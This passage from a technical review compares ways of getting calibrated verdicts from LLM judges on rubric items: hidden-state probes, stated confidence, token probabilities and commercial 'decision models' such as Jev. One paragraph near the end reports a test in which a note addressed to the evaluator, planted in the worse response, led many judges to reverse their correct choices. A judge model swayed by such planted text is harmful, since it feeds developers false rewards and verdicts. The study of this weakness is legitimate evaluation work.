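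Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested probes on actual rubric items. They wanted a cheap judge that could supply rewards while another model was in training, and they built two datasets to find one:

- PointRubric has 1,042 general questions with six criteria and four responses each, for a total of 25,008 labels. The researchers made sure that one response to each question met every criterion and that another scored no more than 3 out of 10.
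- RaR-Science-Static has 1,500 science questions with two responses each, one from the original dataset and one from Qwen3-4B. Each question has its own list of 6 to 11 criteria.

GPT-4o decided whether each response met each criterion. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of its decisions by hand and found a weighted agreement of 90.9%, with mandatory criteria counting for more. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as clarity and completeness.

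They then compared three ways of getting an answer from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The first was the written verdict. The second was the log-probability of Yes minus that of No, counted as yes if above zero. The third was a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, fitted to the GPT-4o labels. The PointRubric columns show accuracy, with more weight on mandatory criteria, and the RaR-Science columns show macro-F1.

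| Judge | PointRubric, written | PointRubric, log-probability | PointRubric, probe | RaR-Science, written | RaR-Science, log-probability | RaR-Science, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

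The probe was best in every row, and its advantage was largest for small judges. On the science questions, the 1.7B probe beat the 8B model's log-probabilities by a wide margin. On PointRubric, the 8B probe was hardly better than the same model's log-probabilities.

Xie and colleagues gave the probe an advantage by choosing its cutoff on labelled data to maximize macro-F1, while keeping the cutoff for the log-probabilities at zero. The 1.7B model's written verdicts were strongly biased towards yes, with 33.7% of its decisions being false yeses and 4.2% false noes. If its log-probabilities had the same bias, a fitted cutoff could have removed part of it. Some of the gap between 0.449 and 0.835 may therefore come from fitting a cutoff rather than from the hidden states, and a comparison with Platt scaling would have shown how much.

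These figures also measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people. The 1.7B probe matched GPT-4o on 84.3% of the science criteria. When GPT-5 regraded a similar set, it matched GPT-4o on 85.3%. A probe this small is unlikely to be as good a judge as GPT-5, so it may have learned some of GPT-4o's grading tendencies along with the criteria.

These figures also don't measure calibration. Xie and colleagues report no ECE or Brier score for the probe's probabilities, and they weighted met and unmet labels differently in training, which shifts the probabilities. If the weights made both classes count equally on a checklist where 77% of items are met, a response with a true probability of 0.86 would get about 0.65. This shift wouldn't matter for a fitted cutoff, but a developer who wants probabilities should remove the weights or recalibrate the probe's output.

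Fitting the main probe and choosing its settings took 18,032 labels, which cost about $12 from GPT-4o. Far fewer labels gave most of the benefit. Macro-F1 was 0.767 with 50 training questions (about 750 labels), 0.805 with 100 and 0.834 with 1,000. These counts exclude the labels used to choose the layer and cutoff. Because the prompt includes the text of the criterion, one probe covered thousands of criteria without a separate fit for each. However, an average over so many criteria doesn't show whether the probe works on any particular one.

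When Xie and colleagues used the judges to supply rewards, the model trained with the 1.7B probe scored 0.643 on science rubrics, up from 0.232 before training. Training with the 8B model's written verdicts gave 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The test had only 100 questions, and the confidence intervals of the two results overlap. The 8B probe did worst of all the reward judges, at 0.506, despite having the highest macro-F1 on the fixed responses. It gave a reward close to 1 to almost every response in a small sample from late in training.

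### Probes for confidence and for review

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, although their judges compared two responses rather than answering yes/no items. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and how uncertain it was, then chose a response. A linear probe on the hidden state of the last token estimated the chance that the choice was right. Radharapu and colleagues fitted the probe by minimizing the Brier score, using about 23,000 labelled pairs for training and testing. The table shows ECE for Llama 70B.

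| Test set | Stated confidence | Share of 10 runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same source as the training data | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| Human preference, same source as the training data | 0.121 | 0.226 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench, new to the probe | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench, new to the probe | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The probe used about a tenth of the computation of ten repeated runs. But here, too, only the probe used labels. Ishii and colleagues found that stated numbers for separate facts improved greatly after temperature scaling, so recalibrating the other scores as well might remove part of the probe's lead.

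Gulati and Wunder compared two ways of ranking solutions to maths problems, which avoids depending on a cutoff. One used the judge's normalized yes probability, and the other used a probe fitted to correct and incorrect solutions. The probe averaged the output of five small neural networks, using activations from the 32 attention heads (small components within the layers) that best separated correct from incorrect solutions in the training data. Reviewing the lowest-ranked 5% of solutions caught a larger share of the errors with the probe than with the yes probability in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points. With Gemma 3 on school maths, the probe caught 39 of the 80 errors, compared with 21 for the yes probability.

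The advantage depended on the review budget. At a 10% budget, it was statistically clear in only four of the six combinations, and at 20% it had disappeared for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 on school maths. These differences may not show up in AUROC, which averages over all budgets. For Qwen2.5 on school maths, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the yes probability (0.858 against 0.873), but at a 5% budget the probe caught 40% of the errors and the yes probability caught 31%.

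### Does the fit transfer?

The usual objection is that a fit may only work on data similar to what it was fitted on. The maths results support this. When Gulati and Wunder fitted a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC fell every time.

| Judge and test set | Yes probability, no fitting | Probe fitted on the same dataset | Probe fitted on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
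| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

In five of six cases, the developer would have done better with the plain yes probability than with a probe from the other dataset. The models' numerical precision and the maximum solution length also differed between the two datasets, so the change of topic may not be the only cause. Probes may do worse on the other dataset because they partly learn what wrong solutions look like. Gulati and Wunder fitted a detector on GSM8K using only seven surface features, such as length and the number of digits, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.771 for Llama on MATH.

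The drop was smaller for rubric items. When Xie and colleagues added responses from two other model families, the 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 on the original responses to 0.741, but the written verdicts scored only 0.394 and the log-probabilities 0.424. On medical rubrics, a probe fitted on science rubrics scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one fitted on medical rubrics. On science rubrics, a probe fitted on medical rubrics scored 0.702, compared with 0.754 for one fitted on science rubrics. GPT-4o supplied the labels in both fields, which may have made the transfer easier.

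The probes of Radharapu and colleagues transferred well to JudgeBench but badly to RewardBench. Their ECE was lower than that of stated confidence for all six standard judges on JudgeBench, and higher for all six on RewardBench. The judges were right more often on RewardBench, so the probes' estimates were too low, while the judges' stated confidence, which is usually too high, happened to be close to their actual accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues present the probes' underconfidence as an advantage where errors would do serious harm, but one would also expect it from a changed base rate. If that is the whole explanation, a few labels from the new data would be enough to correct the constant b. Correcting b would not be enough for the maths probes, because their ranking deteriorated and b does not affect ranking.

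Fitting can make calibration worse even when the topic stays the same. Temperature scaling raised the calibration error of counted answers for two of the four models that Ishii and colleagues tested. A developer should therefore keep some labelled responses out of the fit and use them to compare the corrected probabilities with the raw ones. Any change to the judge, the prompt or the assistant is a reason to repeat the check.

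### Using the labels to train the judge

Labels can also be used to train the judge itself. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their models to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts. On PointRubric, this raised the accuracy of the 1.7B model's written verdicts from 0.518 to 0.902, above its probe's accuracy. On the science questions, the fine-tuned verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 0.708, well below the probe's 0.835. Although the written verdicts on PointRubric improved, accuracy based on the token log-probabilities fell from 0.766 to 0.713.

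Fine-tuning can instead target the confidence that a model states. One approach is reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers and a penalty equal to the Brier score. But a model that nearly always states 0.95 or 1.00 has few chances to be rewarded for a lower number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a preparatory stage called CalibSFT to address this.

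The model first answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 60% were right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers for every target value. It learns the confidence from all of these answers but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

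For Qwen3-8B, CalibSFT alone reduced ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on maths, the subject of the training data. After a standard form of reinforcement learning, ECE was 0.086 with CalibSFT first and 0.145 without it. On general reasoning questions, the corresponding figures were 0.182 and 0.312. CalibSFT alone made the ranking worse on those questions, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612, but AUROC rose to 0.713 after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did not test rubric items, and the higher error outside maths suggests that developers would still need labels from their own checklist.

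## The case for models trained to return probabilities directly

Recalibration and fine-tuning correct the probabilities of a model trained to write text. A *decision model* takes a text and some questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The case for it is that training can reward accurate probabilities directly, so they should need less correction.

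### What goes in and what comes out

To check the advice about the stairs, a developer sends the model the conversation and the item *Does the response tell the user to see a doctor?* The model might return 0.64 for yes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the question types that Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe, accepts. *Noul* returns the probability of yes, so it suits checklist items. *Choice* returns a probability for each of several named options, and *Score* returns one for each level of an ordered scale.

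Unlike an ordinary classifier, which has a fixed set of labels, a decision model accepts new labels in every request, and one request can hold a whole checklist of questions. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes a design in which the model answers each question without seeing its answers to the others. This should prevent earlier answers from swaying later ones, an effect Wei and colleagues observed in small judges, but it needs testing for each model.

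A decision model returns probabilities that already sum to 1 over the permitted answers, so the developer doesn't have to find and normalize the verdict token's probabilities. With an ordinary judge, though, a low total for yes and no is a warning that the question fits badly. The developer loses that warning with a decision model, because its probabilities sum to 1 however badly the question fits. Offering an extra answer may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch offered Jev the option CANNOT_ASSESS on about 8,800 yes/no items. Jev never chose it and never gave it a probability above 0.29.

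Many open decision models use an ordinary language model and restrict softmax to the tokens of the permitted answers, which is the same calculation a developer does when normalizing token probabilities. Others, such as Laya, score a marker placed at each option. Open decision models usually differ from ordinary language models in their training. Two of those that Tang and Zheng describe were trained on labelled answers with a penalty that combines log loss and the Brier score, both of which reward honest estimates.

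Jev also returns a separate "confidence" field, whose formula TypeSafe has not published. Li and colleagues ignored this field and used the largest probability, which for a yes/no item is the verdict confidence c. Rao and Callison-Burch used 2 × |p − 0.5| for yes/no items, which turns a yes probability of 0.83 into 0.66. The rescaled value works for ranking verdicts, but the estimated chance that the verdict is right is still 0.83.

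### What is public about Jev and its rivals

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026. The company calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, and says it is "neither small nor an LLM". TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. It has not disclosed the architecture, the training data or the reward, so outsiders can only test what the model returns. Tang and Zheng say that TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks. The company reports tests on its own workflows, in which the reference answer is the average of two leading language models' answers.

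The price at launch was $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. TypeSafe claims response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, and most independent measurements of single requests fall between 150 and 450.

In an outside test, Rafe and Das, whose study of crash reports Tang and Zheng review, collected 2.4 million answers from Jev and found only probabilities with two decimals, from 0.01 to 1.00. That is too coarse for rare events. If yes means a violation and 2 in 1,000 responses contain one, the probabilities will still add up to at least 10 violations, because each is at least 0.01. A developer also has to cap any probability of 1.00, say at 0.995, before applying Platt scaling.

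Rivals to Jev appeared within weeks. The search company Perplexity released version 1.1 of its Decider on 5 October, with open weights and at about half Jev's price. Decider is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Perplexity has disclosed the sources of its roughly 626,000 training examples, some of which have labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cloudflare and Microsoft have released decision models too. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, including version 1.14 of Jev. Many of them came from a catalogue that had about 30 entries by late October.

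### How they do on rubric items

Rao and Callison-Burch gave Jev, the Decider and three inexpensive language models the same criteria from nine datasets, with 5,003 human-labelled items in total. Two of the datasets, RiceChem and the HealthBench sample, contain only yes/no questions. RiceChem has 819 items about students' chemistry answers, labelled by teaching assistants, and the HealthBench sample has 406. The table shows the results when the decision models returned a probability of yes. "Unmet items passed" is the share of items that humans labelled not met but the judge answered yes to, and ECE is calculated from the probability of yes.

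| Judge | RiceChem, accuracy | RiceChem, unmet items passed | RiceChem, ECE | HealthBench, accuracy | HealthBench, unmet items passed | HealthBench, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.1% | 34.9% | 0.056 | 77.3% | 31.4% | 0.070 |
| Decider | 80.0% | 28.9% | 0.084 | 71.9% | 41.5% | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 30.1% | – | 70.4% | 17.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 21.1% | – | 79.6% | 22.3% | – |
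| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 30.4% | – | 76.4% | 23.9% | – |

Jev was about as accurate as the language models on these items. Over all nine datasets, the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev and took at least 30 times as long. Jev's yes probability also separated met from unmet items well, with an AUROC of 0.86 on RiceChem and 0.84 on HealthBench.

Jev's probabilities also helped show which individual verdicts were likely to be wrong. On the full RiceChem set of 8,392 items, its verdict was wrong 46% of the time when the yes probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, and less than 10% of the time when the probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Calibrated probabilities would give similar error rates.

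The worrying result for compliance work is that Jev accepted about a third of the items that people had marked as not met. On the full RiceChem set, it wrongly answered yes 1,226 times and no 396 times. A developer looking for violations would need to set the cutoff for a yes well above 0.5.

These results don't show that Jev's probabilities are better than an ordinary judge's, because Rao and Callison-Burch collected only verdicts and explanations from the language models, not token probabilities or stated confidence.

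The other seven datasets mostly use scales, such as 1 to 5 for an essay's grammar. Jev did worse on these datasets, which account for all four of its statistically significant losses to a language model. Three of its four significant wins were on the yes/no datasets. Its confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six datasets. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. Jev rated those essays about one level lower than the raters did and matched their level only 13% of the time. The Decider matched it 47% of the time, but its confidence was hardly more useful, with an AUROC of 0.52.

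These AUROCs are computed from confidence in the verdict, whereas the 0.86 on RiceChem is computed from the yes probability, so they can't be compared directly. The datasets also cover different subjects, so these results give only modest support for splitting a graded criterion into yes/no items.

### Shared mistakes

Using a language model to spot-check a decision model's confident verdicts only works if the language model would notice the mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded datasets, 84 in total, and compared them with the answers of three language models. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%).

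Some agreement is expected because most of the judges tended to rate lower than people did. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. These rates would produce 50.3% agreement. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. On HealthBench, where the items are yes/no, they repeated 44.4% of its confident errors, against an expected 24.8%.

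Some of these errors may not be mistakes by the judges. On the datasets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. If a response could reasonably get a 3 or a 4, a 3 from all five judges may reflect something that the majority label leaves out. The raters were unanimous on the other ten items, so disagreement among them can't explain those errors.

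The overlap limits what a *cascade* can achieve, which keeps the cheap judge's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a second judge. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades with Jev as the first judge and chose the thresholds on separate data, none beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average, though many cut costs.

A cascade did better in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where Li and colleagues had Jev choose the better of two responses on 1,610 pairs and sent the 31% with the lowest confidence to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of its price. However, GPT-6 was much stronger than the second judges in the rubric study, and many of the pairs had one objectively correct response. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, people reviewed 69 items on which one of the two models'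 answers differed from the benchmark's label. They agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. A second judge may not have that kind of advantage on rubric items about tone or clarity.

A cascade never corrects the cheap judge's high-confidence errors. The surest way to find these errors is to have people label a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts.

### A low calibration error with 30 confident misses

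In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on a single yes/no question that closely resembles a compliance item. They asked whether a response contains content that "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society", so yes means a violation. The 1,609 responses came from the test set WildGuardTest, and people had labelled 267 of them as harmful.

The researchers compared Jev with two *guard classifiers*, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and read the classifiers' probabilities from the label token. On calibration error alone, Jev did best, with an ECE of 0.014, compared with 0.049 for Llama-Guard-3 and 0.056 for WildGuard.

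Before this test, they had used 100 other labelled responses to pick a confidence threshold of 0.93, the lowest at which at least 95% of the verdicts that met it were right. Jev met that threshold on 80.6% of the 1,609 responses. All 30 errors among these confident verdicts were harmful responses judged harmless, the kind of error a safety team fears most.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a judge gives each of 1,000 responses a 0.03 probability of being harmful, and 30 of them are harmful. The judge is perfectly calibrated on this group. But if the whole dataset contains only 100 harmful responses, the judge has confidently passed 30% of them.

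Jev's results follow this pattern. It flagged no harmless responses and passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones, so at most 237 of its roughly 1,300 confident verdicts were flags. Its 30 errors are therefore between 2.3% and 2.8% of its confident passes, well below the 7% that a confidence of 0.93 or more allows, but they are 11.2% of all harmful responses.

ECE is also insensitive to errors this rare. Even if Jev had given all 30 responses a zero probability of harm, they could have added at most 0.019 (30/1,609) to its ECE. A developer should therefore also report the share of all violations that the judge passes with high confidence.

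On that measure, Jev's advantage over the guard classifiers was much smaller. Lee and colleagues set aside the least confident 19.4% of each judge's verdicts, matching the share of Jev's verdicts that fell below its threshold. Among the rest, Llama-Guard-3 missed 29 harmful responses and raised 4 false alarms, and WildGuard missed 33 and raised 1. With 30% set aside, Jev missed 15 harmful responses, Llama-Guard-3 missed 20, and WildGuard missed 26. Temperature scaling could reduce the classifiers' ECE, but it would not change these counts.

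The misses also overlapped. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of Jev's 30, whereas independent errors would give about 3, and WildGuard missed 16.

Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful responses. But 63% of all responses then fell below the threshold, so another judge or a person would have to assess them. Updating the model to version 1.14.0 helped little, with 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms at the original threshold.

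### The interface or the training

A decision model might do well because of its special output, its training or the strength of the underlying model. Tang and Zheng looked for evidence on this in 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026. Of the 27 that evaluate a model, 21 never compare it with the label probabilities of an ordinary language model. When those 21 papers do include language models, they use the models' written answers or stated probabilities.

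In the five papers that make this comparison, the special output brought little benefit. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect scam calls. The version with a decision-model output had an AUROC of 0.972. The version trained to write its answer had an AUROC of 0.950 when they read the probability of the label token. That score was not statistically significantly different from the 0.974 of a combination of three decision models, and after temperature scaling both kinds of model had an ECE of 0.050. Yu and Yao added a dedicated output layer to a model that answers questions about images, and its accuracy was 0.761, the same as with ordinary token probabilities.

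Tang and Zheng conclude that training on the task and the quality of the underlying model seem to matter more than the output format. A developer who already has an open model may therefore get much of the same benefit by reading its token probabilities. It remains unclear whether this holds for Jev, because nobody outside TypeSafe can train the same underlying model in another way and compare the results.

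### Calibration from one task to the next

The audit also shows how a low overall calibration error can hide higher errors on individual benchmarks. In Guo and colleagues' study of alignment failures, Jev's ECE was 0.047 when they pooled all the benchmarks, but the median ECE for a single benchmark was 0.168. Jev's average probability was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors offset each other in the pooled data.

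The same can happen on a checklist. Suppose a judge gives every response a yes probability of 0.80 on two items, but responses meet the first item 95% of the time and the second 65% of the time. The judge is perfectly calibrated over both items together but off by 15 points on each. A developer who makes decisions about individual items should measure calibration separately for each item that has enough labels.

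Other papers in the audit found different problems. In Rafe and Das's crash study, Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of the labels applied, while people found that 2.7% did. Recalibration on labelled examples cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev was better calibrated than most language models' stated confidence on social-science labels, but some cheap models became better calibrated than Jev with temperature scaling alone. In another experiment, Jev estimated the probability that a number exceeded each of several thresholds. These probabilities should fall as the threshold rises, but in 25 of 48 sets they did not. Decision models are also sensitive to the names of the options.

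All of this evidence comes from the first nine days after Jev's release and covers essentially one version. Tang and Zheng call it an early map of the field.

### Verdicts that take some working out

A decision model cannot reason in writing before it answers, and Li and colleagues found that this matters only for some questions. They compared Jev with sixteen other judges on choosing between two responses, checking answers against supplied evidence, and comparing final answers with a reference. Jev was within three points of GPT-6, at 0.36% of its price, wherever a judge could reach the verdict from the text alone. It was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles.

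None of these were rubric items, but the distinction probably carries over to them. A judge can check from the text alone whether the response tells the user to see a doctor. But checking whether a recommended dose is right for a child's weight takes a calculation, so a decision model may be a poor choice for that item.

Low confidence can sometimes reveal such cases. On 3,744 items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 was right 94.4% of the time. But confidence was less useful for detecting Jev's errors when the wrong response was written in a more elaborate style, with an AUROC of 0.76 on those pairs compared with 0.84 on pairs with matching styles.

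Subramanian tests the role of reasoning more directly. Kev-4B, a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B, picked the correct response in 68.3% of the JudgeBench pairs when it answered a checklist about each response. Qwen3.5-4B reached 84.0% when it could reason first, but the median time per judgment was then 117 seconds instead of 0.7.

### How much the newer models differ

Subramanian's comparison suggests that the label "decision model" is a poor guide to calibration. These ECE figures are for choosing the better of two responses, so they measure calibration on whether response A beats response B, not on whether a response meets a criterion.

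| Judge | ECE, pairwise choices |
|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.019 |
| DReX-Max | 0.024 |
| Perplexity's Decider 1.2 | 0.038 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 0.039 |
| Mercury-Decide | 0.067 |
| Cloudflare's Clef | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 0.087 |

The language models wrote their probabilities as text, so the comparison doesn't include token probabilities. Four of the 14 decision models were better calibrated than every language model in the table, and four were worse than all of them. The figures pool several benchmarks, so they could hide larger errors on each one, as in the study by Guo and colleagues.

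Subramanian also had the decision models answer yes/no questions about each response separately, six general ones and three to six written for the prompt. Each response's score was the average log-odds of the answers. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, this raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points for four of the weaker models, compared with choosing between two responses directly. It rarely helped the five strongest. The study reports no calibration figures for the yes/no answers.

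The models also differed in how easily the text under review could manipulate them. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse response, five decision models each reversed at most 4.7% of their correct choices. The other nine reversed between 16.7% and 49.0%, including Jev, which reversed 23.3% despite having the lowest calibration error of all the judges. Low calibration error doesn't guarantee resistance to manipulation, so a developer whose users can influence the assistant's responses should run a similar test before relying on the probabilities.

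## Which signal is best calibrated on rubric items

In the most direct test of this question, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared stated confidence, agreement between five runs, and token probabilities on yes/no rubric items from student grading. Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probabilities. They did not recalibrate the scores.

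### Seven judges and 22,755 graded answers

The study used three datasets. The full RiceChem set has 8,392 graded cases covering four questions and 27 rubric items. SciEntsBank has 10,804 short answers to 200 science questions, and Beetle has 3,559 short answers to 56 questions about electronics. Each case consists of a question, a student's answer, a rubric item and a yes/no label.

The three small judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-20B. The four large ones were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. Every prompt required an answer in JSON, a text format with named fields, with yes or no in the "verdict" field. The paper describes the prompts but does not print them.

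Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues calculated the verdict confidence, c, in a different way for each method:

- **Stated confidence:** the judge also wrote a whole number s from 1 to 10, and c = (s − 1) / 9.
- **Repeated runs:** c was the share of five runs that gave the majority verdict.
- **Token probability:** c was the total probability of all spellings of the verdict the judge had written, counting only the 20 most probable tokens.

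They did not normalize the token probability over yes and no. The smaller judge in the earlier example gave 0.54 to spellings of yes and 0.36 to spellings of no, so its yes would get a confidence of 0.54 instead of 0.60.

| Dataset and judges | ECE, stated | ECE, five runs | ECE, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, five runs | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, small | 0.162 | 0.229 | 0.212 | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.565 |
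| SciEntsBank, small | 0.208 | 0.227 | 0.215 | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.577 |
| Beetle, small | 0.221 | 0.264 | 0.251 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.557 |
| RiceChem, large | 0.150 | 0.218 | 0.250 | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.644 |
| SciEntsBank, large | 0.121 | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.639 | 0.550 | 0.657 |
| Beetle, large | 0.156 | 0.249 | 0.262 | 0.635 | 0.539 | 0.618 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE in every row, and the result doesn't depend on one unusual judge. On RiceChem it had a lower ECE than repeated runs for all seven judges, and on SciEntsBank for six of them. On Beetle it had a lower ECE than token probabilities for six of the seven. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average ECE, at 0.100, and setting its reasoning effort to low, medium or high changed its ECE by at most 0.009 on any dataset.

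Repeated runs used five times as much compute and added little. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the items, four agreed on 6.1%, and the runs split three to two on the remaining 4.5%. The average confidence was therefore about 0.97, but only about 74% of the verdicts were right. This 0.23 gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE.

The many ties also explain the weak ranking. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of items overall but on only half of the items with split votes. Split votes then make up 21% of its wrong verdicts and 7% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.57. The measured AUROCs range from 0.539 to 0.575.

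### How much of the lead comes from the scale

The large judges' token probabilities were apparently close to 1 on nearly every item. A judge that reports 1.0 for every verdict has an ECE equal to its error rate. On RiceChem, these judges had an error rate of 25.6% and an ECE of 0.250. The figures were 21.9% and 0.215 on SciEntsBank, and 26.8% and 0.262 on Beetle.

The set-up may have contributed to this. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that answer-token probabilities exceed 0.999 in structured JSON output, and four of the seven judges in the grading study were reasoning models. The study therefore can't show how well calibrated the yes probability would be for a judge that immediately answers with a bare Yes or No.

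The missing normalization probably doesn't explain the high ECE. These judges were already overconfident, and normalizing can only raise c, because it divides the probability by a total of at most 1. Normalizing could still change the ranking, because the unnormalized probability also falls when the judge might write something other than a verdict.

The conversion of the 1-to-10 scale is more suspect. An 8 becomes 0.78, which happens to be close to the judges' accuracy of about 75%, so a judge that wrote 8 for every item would have an ECE of only 0.03.

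Other conversions are just as defensible. Dividing by 10 turns a score of 8 into 0.80. If a judge uses 1 for a pure guess and 10 for certainty, a score of s becomes 0.5 + (s − 1) / 18.

| Number the judge writes | (s − 1) / 9 | s / 10 | 0.5 + (s − 1) / 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues did not test other conversions, but their published averages allow a rough estimate. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.166 and an accuracy of about 74%. If the judges were overconfident at every level, their average confidence was about 0.91. Dividing by 10 would then raise the ECE to about 0.175, and the conversion that starts at 0.5 would raise it to about 0.21. With the second conversion, stated confidence would still come first, but its lead over token probabilities would shrink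 from 0.07 to about 0.02. The true figures depend on how often each judge wrote each number.

An experiment outside grading supports the suspicion. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied when models decline to answer. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, much worse than the 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities after temperature scaling. Fitting stated confidence to labelled answers with isotonic regression lowered its ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. The researchers attribute the poor raw calibration to how they had converted the confidence levels into probabilities, so the ECE of a raw stated number probably depends partly on the conversion.

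### What is left after the level is right

In all six rows of the grading table, the raw scores had a worse Brier score than a constant equal to the judge's accuracy would have. A judge that always reports its own accuracy, a, has a Brier score of a(1 − a), where lower is better. For the large judges on RiceChem, that would be about 0.191, while their stated confidence scored 0.209. Among the individual large judges, only GPT-OSS-120B beat its constant, with 0.182 against 0.187 on RiceChem and 0.162 against 0.165 on SciEntsBank.

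A developer needs labelled items to know the constant, but the comparison shows that for nearly all of these judges, the harm from overconfidence outweighed the benefit of separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

Stated confidence had the best average Brier score overall, at 0.223, against 0.241 for repeated runs and 0.244 for token probabilities. But for the small judges, token probabilities were best on SciEntsBank (0.227, against 0.255 for stated confidence) and narrowly best on Beetle (0.266 against 0.271).

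Ranking matters more than raw calibration to a developer who plans to recalibrate. For the large judges, token probabilities ranked verdicts better than stated confidence did on RiceChem and SciEntsBank, but worse on Beetle. The highest AUROC, 0.728, came from token probabilities on SciEntsBank, using the Qwen3-80B version without extended reasoning. Confidence values that all round to 1 can still rank verdicts usefully, since 0.99 and 0.9999 are far apart in log-odds.

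However, none of the signals ranked verdicts well. No average in the table exceeds 0.66. On other data, the decision model Jev reached 0.839 and 0.740 on two sets of yes/no verification questions in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026).

### Evidence from pairwise choices

A second comparison also favours asking for a number, but it concerns choices between two responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares a model's stated probability that response A is better than response B with the token probabilities of "A" and "B". The test grouped 490 pairs by the probability that each method gave to A.

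| Range of the probability | Average stated probability | How often A was better | Average token probability | How often A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
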